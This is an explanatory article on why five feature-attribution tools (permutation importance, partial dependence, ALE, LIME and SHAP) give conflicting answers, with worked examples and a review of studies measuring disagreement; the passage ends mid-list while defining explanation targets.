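# Why feature-attribution tools disagree: permutation importance, partial dependence, ALE, LIME and SHAP

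## What the five tools compute

Feature-attribution methods describe which inputs, or features, a predictive model relies on. A model that estimates the risk of default on a loan might use the applicant's age, income and existing debts as features. An attribution is a number that a tool assigns to a feature to measure how much it matters or contributes. Five tools are in common use for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature: permutation importance, partial dependence, accumulated local effects (ALE), LIME and SHAP. Analysts who apply different tools to the same model often get conflicting answers, largely because the tools compute different quantities.

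Molnar (2022) explains in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* that demand for such tools comes from the kind of model now in use. A linear regression has one coefficient per feature, which a reader can interpret more or less in isolation. Neural networks and boosted trees often predict better, but their parameters do not map onto the effects of single features. Banks and health-care providers still have to audit the models they use, and a model may have learned a social bias that its accuracy on test data does not reveal. All five tools are model-agnostic, so an analyst can use them by feeding in cases and reading off predictions, without access to the model's inner workings.

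Here, a fitted model is a function f that takes the values of d features, x1 to xd, and returns a prediction f(x1, …, xd), such as a price, a probability or a score. "Fitted" means that training is over and f no longer changes. The analyst also has a dataset of n cases, usually with the true outcome y for each.

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a local explanation describes its prediction for one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a local example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Another patient with the same diagnosis could have a different list. A feature that matters over the whole dataset may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. Permutation importance, partial dependence and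 ALE give global explanations. LIME and SHAP give local ones, although analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to get a global ranking.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

To measure what a feature contributes, a tool has to compare the model's behaviour with and without that feature. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods this way, including permutation importance, LIME and SHAP. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so in practice "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another, and the result depends heavily on where the replacement comes from.

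An example dataset describes ten people by two features, age and retirement status. Five are 30 and working, and the other five are 70 and retired. A model predicts weekly spending on travel to work, and an analyst wants its prediction for a 30-year-old whose retirement status is unknown.

Marginal replacement draws the missing value from the whole dataset, ignoring the other features. Half of the ten people are retired, so half of the draws produce a retired 30-year-old. If f returns 40 dollars for a working 30-year-old and 10 for a retired one, the average is 25. Conditional replacement draws a value that is plausible given the other features. Every 30-year-old in the data works, so every draw is "working" and the average is 40.

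The 10-dollar figure may be unreliable because the data contain no retired 30-year-olds, so the model has to extrapolate to a combination of values unlike any in its data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example of retired children. But conditional replacement uses age to fill in retirement status, so the 40-dollar figure mixes how the model uses age with what age reveals about retirement.

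In symbols, let S be the set of features whose values the analyst keeps, and let capital letters stand for values drawn at random from the data. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, write the two averages as follows:

- marginal: the mean of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all cases
- conditional: the mean of f(X) among cases in which X_S = x_S

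A simpler option is to insert one fixed baseline value for each missing feature. For a linear model, a baseline equal to the features' means gives the same result as marginal replacement. When the features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same result for any model, because knowing the values of some features doesn't change the distribution of the rest.

### Permutation importance

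Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Shuffling is a form of marginal replacement. It keeps the feature's distribution but breaks its relationship with the outcome and the other features.

Breiman proposed permutation importance in *Random Forests* in 2001, for a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree grows from a random sample of the data, so the cases left out of that sample, called "out of bag", can serve as test cases for the tree. Breiman shuffled one feature among those cases, ran them down the tree, and repeated this for every tree. He then collected the trees' votes and reported the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one particular issue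 tripled the error. A forest using only that issue had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as one using all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, generalised the idea to any model by shuffling the inputs of the model as a whole rather than those of each tree. The procedure needs a loss function L, which scores how bad a prediction is; squared error is the usual choice for numerical outcomes. The analyst computes the average loss on the data as they stand, shuffles column j, computes the average loss again, and subtracts:

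PIⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(vᵢ, restᵢ)) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the value of feature j that case i receives in the shuffle, and restᵢ is case i's own values of the other features. Each case keeps its own outcome yᵢ.

Fisher and colleagues prefer a ratio, the shuffled loss divided by the original loss. If the loss goes from 10 to 15, the difference is 5 and the ratio is 1.5. A feature the model ignores has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Scores can fall below these values when the model treats a feature as raising the outcome but the feature actually lowers it, because shuffling the column can then reduce the loss. The difference is in units of loss, which are squared dollars for a house-price model evaluated with squared error.

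A single random shuffle gives a noisy estimate, so Fisher and colleagues combine each case's value of the feature with the remaining data of every other case and average the loss over all n(n − 1) pairings. For 100 cases, this takes 9,900 predictions, compared with 100 for a single shuffle. They also offer an alternative that needs fewer predictions, which splits the data in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves. Both of their estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over repeated samples.

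An older method deletes the feature, trains a second model without it and compares the two models' errors. Fisher and colleagues point out that because this comparison involves two models, it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. The second model can often compensate for the missing feature by using others. Permutation importance, like the other four tools here, does not change the model f.

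### Partial dependence and the curves behind it

Permutation importance gives each feature a single number that doesn't show direction, so a feature that raises predictions can score the same as one that lowers them. Partial dependence gives a curve. Friedman (2001) introduced it in *Greedy Function Approximation* as a way to interpret boosted trees and noted that it works for any "black box" method.

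To compute one point on the curve, the analyst picks a value v of feature j, writes v into that column for every case, leaves all other columns as they are, and averages the n predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values traces out the curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, restᵢ)

Suppose a model predicts monthly rent as 10 dollars per square metre plus 300 dollars if the flat is central. The data contain three flats: a central one of 40 square metres and two outlying ones of 60 and 80. To compute partial dependence at 50 square metres, the analyst sets all three areas to 50 and averages the predictions of 800, 500 and 500 dollars, which gives 600. At 70 square metres the predictions are 1,000, 700 and 700, and their average is 800. The partial dependence curve therefore rises by 200 dollars over 20 square metres, or 10 dollars per square metre, as in the model.

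The curve's height is in the units of the prediction, which are dollars here. For a classifier, the height is a probability or its log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. The formula doesn't use the outcome y, so partial dependence describes what the model predicts whether or not the predictions are accurate.

The replacement is again marginal, because every case receives the value v even if v fits badly with the rest of that case's data. Friedman chose this because averaging only over cases in which the feature really has the value v would mix the model's dependence on the feature with apparent dependence that comes from the feature's association with other features. With marginal averaging, the curve fully describes how the prediction varies with the feature if the feature's contribution is a separate term added to the rest of the model or a separate factor multiplying it. In other models,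 the curve is only a summary.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the n curves separately before averaging them. Each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve traces the prediction for one case as the analyst varies one feature and holds the case's other values fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the rent example, the three ICE curves are parallel lines. Two coincide, and the central flat's line is 300 dollars above them. An additive model always produces parallel curves because it is a sum of main effects, each depending on one feature alone. Curves that diverge or cross indicate an interaction, which is a part of the output that depends on two or more features jointly and cannot be split into main effects.

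Goldstein and colleagues applied ICE plots to a random forest that predicts median house prices in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the average age of the houses was largely flat, with perhaps a slight fall, but some ICE curves rose with age and others fell. To make such differences easier to see, they also shifted all the curves to start from zero at the lowest age. The shifted curves spread apart by as much as 14% of the range of prices.

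### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, designed ALE to produce a curve for each feature, as partial dependence does, but without moving cases far from the data. Averaging predictions only over cases that actually have a given feature value would also stay close to the data, but Friedman objected to this method, and Apley's example shows why. If f = x1 + x2² and the two features rise together, the average prediction among cases with a given x1 is x1 plus the average of x2² among those cases, so the curve for x1 contains much of the effect of x2.

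ALE gets around this by averaging changes in the prediction instead of its level. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the range of feature j into K intervals, with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. Apley places the edges so that each interval holds about the same number of cases.
2. For every case in an interval, compute two predictions, one with the feature at the interval's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge. All the case's other values stay the same. Take the difference.
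3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

As a formula, with nₖ for the number of cases in interval k:

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, restᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, restᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the inner sum over the cases in interval k.

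With f = x1 + x2² and interval edges at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the differences for x1 are 1, 1 and 1, because x2² is the same in each pair of predictions and cancels. Accumulating these differences gives heights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a straight line of slope 1. For x2, x1 cancels and the differences are 1, 3 and 5, which accumulate to heights of 0, 1, 4 and 9, the squares of the edges. ALE therefore recovers each term of the model up to a constant, however strongly the two features are correlated. Apley shows that this holds for any additive model and that partial dependence shares the property.

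The vertical axis of an ALE plot has the units of the prediction, but its zero is the feature's average effect. The curve therefore shows deviations from that average, while a partial dependence curve shows the level of the prediction. A height of 50 at some income means that, according to the accumulated effects, this income puts the prediction 50 above the average over the data. ALE also takes less computation because it needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence needs one per case for every grid point. Apley calculates that partial dependence with 50 grid points takes 25 times as much computation.

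ALE's way of replacing feature values resembles conditional replacement, since only cases already near a value contribute to the curve there. But ALE moves each case to the edges of its interval, and if the intervals are wide, some of those positions can lie outside the data.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which relies on the fact that a complicated function can be nearly linear near a given point. LIME fits a weighted linear model g to the predictions of f around one case x, and the coefficients of g are the explanation.

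The tool first generates several thousand artificial cases by altering the values of x. For text, altering means deleting words, and for images it means greying out patches. For tables, as Covert and colleagues describe it, LIME draws replacement values from a chosen distribution. The model f then supplies a prediction for every artificial case. Each case z receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D(x, z) from the original:

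π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ sets how fast the weights fall off. Last, LIME picks the linear model that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to cap the number of features at some K that a person can take in. In practice they select K features with the lasso, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by weighted least squares.

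For example, suppose a model has one feature and predicts f(x) = x². To explain the case x = 3, we add two artificial neighbours, 2 and 4, with equal weight. The predictions at 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 9 and 16, and the best straight line through these points has a slope of 6. The same procedure gives a slope of −6 around x = −3. Around x = 0, the predictions are 1, 0 and 1, so the slope is 0, although f depends on x everywhere. Each slope correctly describes the function around the point where it was calculated.

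The units of a LIME coefficient depend on how the linear model codes its inputs. If it uses the feature values themselves, as in this calculation, the coefficient is a slope, measured in units of prediction per unit of feature. Ribeiro and colleagues code words and image patches differently, using a yes-or-no input for whether an artificial case keeps the original value. With that coding, the coefficient is the difference in prediction associated with keeping the value.

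In the LIME paper's text example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME helped show that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

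LIME does not guarantee that its linear model fits f well. If f bends sharply even close to x, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring the fit on the artificial cases and reporting it with the coefficients.

### SHAP

For a single case, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction and divides it among the features. The reference is normally the model's average prediction over the background data, the cases from which SHAP draws replacement values for features it treats as absent. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the rule for this division from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had devised it in 1953 to split a joint payoff among players.

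Take another rent model, with area and district as the two players. The average prediction is 1,000 dollars. For one particular flat the prediction is 1,060 with only the area known, 1,020 with only the district known, and 1,100 with both. The gap to share out is 100 dollars. If the analyst reveals the area first, the prediction goes from 1,000 to 1,060 and then to 1,100, so area earns 60 and district 40. If the district comes first, the prediction goes to 1,020 and then to 1,100, so district earns 20 and area 80. Neither order has a better claim than the other. Shapley's rule averages them:

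- area: (60 + 80) / 2 = 70
- district: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30

The two attributions add up to the full 100. Area alone adds 60 and district alone adds 20. The remaining 20 appears only when both are known, and the rule splits it equally between them.

With more features there are more orders, and the rule averages over all of them. Write v(S) for the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution to feature j is

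φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark denotes the factorial (3! = 3 · 2 · 1). The second bracket is what j adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. For two features both weights are 1/2, as in the rent calculation. For three they are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after either one of the others alone, and 1/3 for joining last.

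Each attribution is in units of the prediction and has a sign. To rank features globally, an analyst averages the absolute values of each feature's attributions over the dataset. The exact sum requires v for every possible set of features, and 20 features have 1,048,576 sets, so Lundberg and Lee estimate it by sampling or by a specially weighted regression.

They also prove that Shapley's formula is the only one with three properties among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, a class that includes LIME. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the reference prediction to sum to the actual prediction. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case to receive zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of the other features.

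This theorem, which has given SHAP a reputation as the one principled attribution, proves uniqueness only once the analyst has fixed the value function v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, states that the choice of v remains open. A model does not come with a rule for predicting from only some of its inputs. Marginal replacement is one such rule, and conditional replacement is another. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average but, to make it computable, treat the features as independent, which amounts to marginal replacement. Several variants of SHAP exist because v can be chosen in different ways.

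### A model on which the tools agree

With all five definitions in place, it helps to have one case in which they do not conflict. Let

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2

and let each feature be −1 or 1. In a large dataset the four combinations are equally common, so the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is exact: the true outcome y always equals f.

Partial dependence for x1 averages f over x2, whose mean is 0. The curve runs from −2 at x1 = −1 to 2 at x1 = 1, a slope of 2. The ICE curves are the parallel lines 2·x1 + 1 and 2·x1 − 1. The same calculation for x2 gives a slope of 1.

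For ALE, a single interval from −1 to 1 is enough. Moving any case across it in x1 changes the prediction by 4 over a distance of 2, again a slope of 2. The same move in x2 changes the prediction by 2, a slope of 1.

LIME fits a linear model to predictions that are already linear. If it uses the feature values as inputs and is allowed to keep both features, the fit is exact, with coefficients 2 and 1 for every case and weighting.

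For the case (1, 1), the model predicts 3, and its average prediction is 0. If only x1 is known, the expected prediction is 2, and if only x2 is known, it is 1. Each feature adds the same amount whichever comes first, so SHAP attributes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. In the other three cases, only the signs differ. This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's general result for linear models with independent features, where the attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean.

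To compute permutation importance, we shuffle x1, which leaves its value unchanged in half of the cases and flips it in the other half. A flip changes the prediction by 4. Since the model was exact, this raises the squared error from 0 to 16, so the average rise is 8. Flipping x2 changes the prediction by 2 and raises the squared error by 4, so the average rise is 2. In general, the permutation importance of a feature in an exact linear model is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The ratio form of Fisher and colleagues is undefined here because its denominator, the original error, is zero.

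| Tool | Quantity | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | slope of the curve | 2 | 1 |
| ALE | slope of the curve | 2 | 1 |
| LIME | coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | attribution in the case (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | average absolute attribution | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | rise in mean squared error | 8 | 2 |

Every row ranks x1 first. The ratio is four to one in the last row and two to one in the others only because of squaring.

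The ranking here also assumes that the two features have distributions of the same shape. Suppose x1 is 0 in 24 cases out of 25 and otherwise 5 or −5 with equal chance. Its variance is still 1 and its permutation importance is still 8, but its average absolute SHAP value falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is below x2's value of 1. Squaring gives the rare large values far more weight than taking absolute values does.

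The other simplifications have different effects. Because f is additive, the ICE curves are parallel, and a slope doesn't depend on which cases a tool averages over. Because f is linear, the slope is the same everywhere, so the width of LIME's neighbourhood doesn't matter. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same SHAP values. Because the model is exact, permutation importance under squared error equals the average squared change in the prediction, as Borgonovo and colleagues prove. This equality no longer holds when a model has fitted some noise, since shuffling a column of pure noise can change the model's predictions considerably without changing its error on new data.

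## What counts as disagreement and how common it is

The five tools gave matching answers for 2·x1 + x2 because that model was additive, linear and exact and its features were independent. Models in practical use rarely meet all these conditions, and several research groups have measured how far explanations then diverge. The literature uses "disagreement" for three different comparisons:

- between two tools on one model
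- between two runs of one tool on one model
- between two models of similar accuracy, with one tool explaining both

The main concern here is disagreement between two tools on the same fixed model. Repeated runs of one tool can also differ because the tool samples randomly, and these differences can be as large as the effect an analyst wants to study. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping numerical features into five or more bins changed LIME's output no more than rerunning LIME did.

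### Two accurate models with different explanations

Conflicting explanations of two models can both be correct, because the models can make the same predictions using different features. Suppose a dataset contains each person's height twice, as x1 and as an exact copy x2. Model f returns x1 and model g returns x2, so their predictions are always the same. SHAP with marginal replacement correctly gives all the credit to x1 for f and to x2 for g.

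In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often this kind of conflict occurs across 24 datasets and five types of model. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and one was linear (logistic regression). Average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana used only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class (about 68%) and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

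The disagreement rate in the study depends on how disagreement is defined. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs of feature rankings differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had no top-three feature in common. Over the whole study, 35.4% of the pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Pairs of tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, and pairs of a tree-based model with logistic regression had 0.42. In one dataset, on people's incomes, Thackshanaramana took 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same class. The leading features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor checking for reliance on sex would raise a concern about the logistic regression but not XGBoost.

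Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. To rule out random variation in training, the study compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and found a rank correlation of exactly 1 with no spread. This suggests that changing the seed did not change the model, which would make the control weak. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the trees and for logistic regression, so part of the gap between these model types may come from the algorithms. In a further experiment, the average rank correlation was 0.55 for pairs of neural networks, only slightly above the 0.51 to 0.53 for pairs of different model types.

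Equally accurate models don't always get different explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models of wine quality from two model families, and LIME ranked the same feature first for all of them on nearly every test case. The dataset was comparatively simple, and SHAP's explanations varied more between models than LIME's. Thackshanaramana saw a similar pattern on five datasets, where the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.08 with LIME, compared with 0.26 with SHAP in the main study. LIME's local linear fits may smooth over real differences between models.

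### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Even when the model is the same, we can't compare two tools by subtracting one tool's scores from the other's, because the tools' outputs have different units. For a model of monthly rent, permutation importance under squared error is in squared dollars, a SHAP value is in dollars, and a LIME coefficient may be in dollars per square metre. Partial dependence and ALE produce curves rather than single scores.

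Even a ranking can depend on units. Suppose LIME fits a coefficient of 2 dollars per year of age and 0.01 dollars per dollar of income, so age ranks first. If the analyst records income in thousands of dollars, its coefficient becomes 10 and income ranks first, although the model's predictions are the same. LIME coefficients are therefore comparable only if the features have a common scale. Changing a feature's units does not change SHAP values.

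*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) converts a LIME slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from its mean. If the slope for area is 10 dollars per square metre and the average flat is 50 square metres, the contribution of area for a 60-square-metre flat is 10 × (60 − 50) = 100 dollars. Like a SHAP value, this contribution is a deviation from a reference, in units of the prediction.

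To rank features by their partial dependence or ALE curves, an analyst has to reduce each curve to a number, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose the curve for feature A is at −2 for half of the cases and at 2 for the other half, while the curve for feature B is at 5 for one case in ten and at 0 for the rest. B has the larger range (5 against 4), but A has the larger standard deviation (2 against 1.5), so the ranking depends on the summary chosen, even within a single tool. The summary also discards the curve's shape. As Selbæk and Hammer point out, partial dependence and ALE can agree exactly on how important the features are and still produce different curves.

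### Six measures of agreement

Researchers who compare local explanations mostly look at the ranks and signs of the scores rather than their size. The usual measures come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2024, first released in 2022). Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom regularly encountered conflicting explanations. Asked what counted as a conflict, the interviewees named different top features, a different order among the top features, and opposite signs. Some also cared about the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

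Four of the resulting measures use only the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when ranking them. Each is a share of k, from 0 to 1:

- **Feature agreement** counts the features that are in both top-k lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts those that are in both lists at the same rank.
- **Sign agreement** counts those that are in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed-rank agreement** counts those that are in both lists with the same rank and the same sign.

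The other two apply to any set of n features the analyst chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two explanations. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that the two explanations place in the same order.

The following invented example shows two explanations of one applicant's predicted risk of default. They use different scales, which doesn't matter for these measures.

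| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −8 | 1 | −0.20 | 3 |
| Debt | +6 | 2 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Age | −4 | 3 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Savings | −2 | 4 | −0.10 | 4 |
| Years in job | +1 | 5 | +0.05 | 5 |

With k = 3, both lists consist of income, debt and age, so feature agreement is 3/3. Only debt has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only income and age have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed-rank agreement is 0.

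The rank differences for the five features are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Of the ten pairs of features, only the three pairs among income, debt and age change order, so pairwise rank agreement is 7/10.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 3 | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement, k = 3 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 0.33 |
| Signed-rank agreement, k = 3 | 0.00 |
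| Rank correlation | 0.60 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.70 |

The measured agreement also depends on k. At k = 1, the two explanations have different top features, so all four top-k measures are 0. At k = 5, feature agreement must be 1 because both lists contain every feature.

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. By these thresholds, explanations A and B agree on two measures, feature agreement and rank correlation, and disagree on the other four. Someone who wants to know which three features to investigate can use either explanation, but an applicant who asks whether her debts counted against her gets opposite answers from the two.

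Rank-based measures can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a visible disagreement. If two features have attributions of 8.01 and 8.00, a change of 0.02 in one of them can reverse their order. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports cases where SHAP values stayed close but the rankings changed substantially. Measuring the distance between values would miss those reversals, while a rank measure doesn't show how small the changes in value were. The six measures have nonetheless become common. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, adopted all of them. The two that use signs don't suit permutation importance, because its sign shows whether shuffling a feature raised or lowered the error, not whether the feature raised or lowered a prediction.

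### The first systematic measurement

Krishna and colleagues compared six local methods on four datasets and six models. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates attributions by weighted regression. The other four use the model's gradient, the rate at which the prediction responds to a very small change in each input. Vanilla Gradient uses the gradient directly, and Gradient times Input multiplies it by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over points around the case being explained. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline to the case, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two in each feature.

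The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features describing criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features describing borrowers. Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network on each. They applied LIME and KernelSHAP to all four models, but the gradient methods only to the logistic regression and the neural network, since tree-based models have no usable gradient. They used 2,000 samples for the methods that rely on sampling, after checking that more would not noticeably change the results, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

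For the neural network on COMPAS, feature agreement among the top five features and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Feature agreement is high partly because the dataset has only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71, close to the paper's 0.75 threshold for agreement, although their rank agreement would average only 0.14. A moderately high feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that two methods give similar explanations.

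Rank correlation has no such floor, and it varied widely. For 14 of the 15 pairs formed by the six methods, the correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning the two methods ranked features in partly reversed order. Rank agreement also fell as the researchers increased k.

Explanations sometimes disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more features allow more possible orders and signs. But when they added datasets with up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not rise drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. On both main tabular datasets, explanations of the neural network disagreed at least as much as those of the logistic regression, possibly because a simple local approximation describes a complicated model less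 well.

The methods agreed less on text than on tabular data. The text model classified news sentences by topic, using words as features. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement and signed-rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

On images, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Both attributed the prediction to the same large labelled regions of each picture. The gradient methods worked on single pixels, and the rank correlation between two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. Because both the methods and the feature sizes differed, these figures do not show that explanations are more reliable for images than for tables.

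The study is less relevant to the five tools than its title suggests, because it leaves out permutation importance, partial dependence and ALE. Only one of its 15 pairs of methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, compares two of the five tools. Six pairs compare two gradient methods, and these include several of the strongest conflicts on COMPAS, such as the one between Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients. The results show that local methods often conflict, but an average over all 15 pairs would be a poor estimate of how often LIME and SHAP do.

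### How practitioners chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 participants, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and judged how far each pair agreed. In 68% of the responses, the participant thought the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this percentage does not estimate how common disagreement is.

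Participants who saw a conflict then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered that it depends. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods in a conflict, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for Gradient times Input. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- 33% of the reasons concerned the method's theory, stability or publication date
- 32% were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition
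- 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data

Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition is risky when the goal is to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on words in message headers, and an analyst who preferred intuitive explanations might have rejected the explanation that showed this.

Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered conflicting explanations. Seven of the 14 resolved conflicts by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method. Five had no clear way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The paper's conclusion that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were uncertain therefore refers to 12 of 14 people. The researchers recruited participants through groups and mailing lists devoted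 to explainable machine learning, whose members probably run several tools on one model more often than other analysts do.

### Tree-based models and global tools

Random forests and boosted trees are common choices for tabular data, but gradient methods cannot explain them. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared six local methods that can, including LIME, three versions of SHAP and Tree Interpreter, which follows a case down each tree and credits the features at the splits. On four real and 24 synthetic datasets, the methods' attributions differed notably in size and sign, so conflict between local explanations is not limited to gradient methods.

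In half of the synthetic datasets, the outcome was true when exactly one of two conditions held, so both features were equally necessary. The SHAP versions still favoured one over the other. Ayad and colleagues treat equal importance as the correct answer, but a fitted model does not have to use the features equally. With noise-free data and independent features, the random forest reached 85% accuracy and its built-in importance scores were 0.69 and 0.31, so an uneven attribution may describe that forest accurately.

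Measurements that include global tools are scarcer and address somewhat different questions. Selbæk and Hammer compared partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME on 13 real datasets. They turned each tool's output into one curve per feature, which for SHAP and LIME meant averaging the contributions of cases with similar feature values. For each new case, they added up the curves' values at that case's feature values and tested how well the sum reproduced the model's prediction. SHAP did best on the real data, where features depend on one another. On synthetic data with independent features, partial dependence was slightly ahead of SHAP. The scores show that the tools preserve different amounts of information about a model, but they don't measure how often the tools conflict, since two tools could reproduce the predictions equally well and still rank the features differently.

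*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of disagreement that covers both global and local tools. Two explanations disagree if they differ because of how they replace missing features or how they credit interactions between features. The definition applies only when both explanations describe the same kind of thing, such as one prediction or the model's error over a dataset. A SHAP value for one applicant and a permutation importance for the whole dataset cannot disagree in this sense, even if they rank different features first. Krishna and colleagues' measures, which need only two ranked lists, would count the same pair as a conflict.

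Herbinger and colleagues also measured disagreement on bike-rental data, for both permutation importance and partial dependence, but they reported it as a percentage of the disagreement over the whole dataset. Their figures therefore show how much disagreement shrinks when an analyst divides the data into suitable regions. Neither they nor Selbæk and Hammer set out to measure how often global tools conflict with one another, or with averaged SHAP values, across ordinary tabular datasets.

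## Explaining one prediction, all predictions or the model's errors

A tool can explain one prediction, the variation of predictions over the data, or the model's error. Feature rankings for these targets can differ even when every calculation is exact. *GRANITE* defines disagreement in a way that excludes differences between explanations of different targets, but analysts compare SHAP and permutation rankings and expect the same features at the top.

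### Three targets

Fumagalli and colleagues define each target as a "game", in the sense of the game theory behind SHAP. A game is a function v(S) that gives a value to every set S of features. All three games start from F_S(x), the model's average prediction for case x when the analyst keeps only the features in S and replaces the rest. They differ in what they do with it:

- one prediction: v(S) = F_S(x) for a single case x
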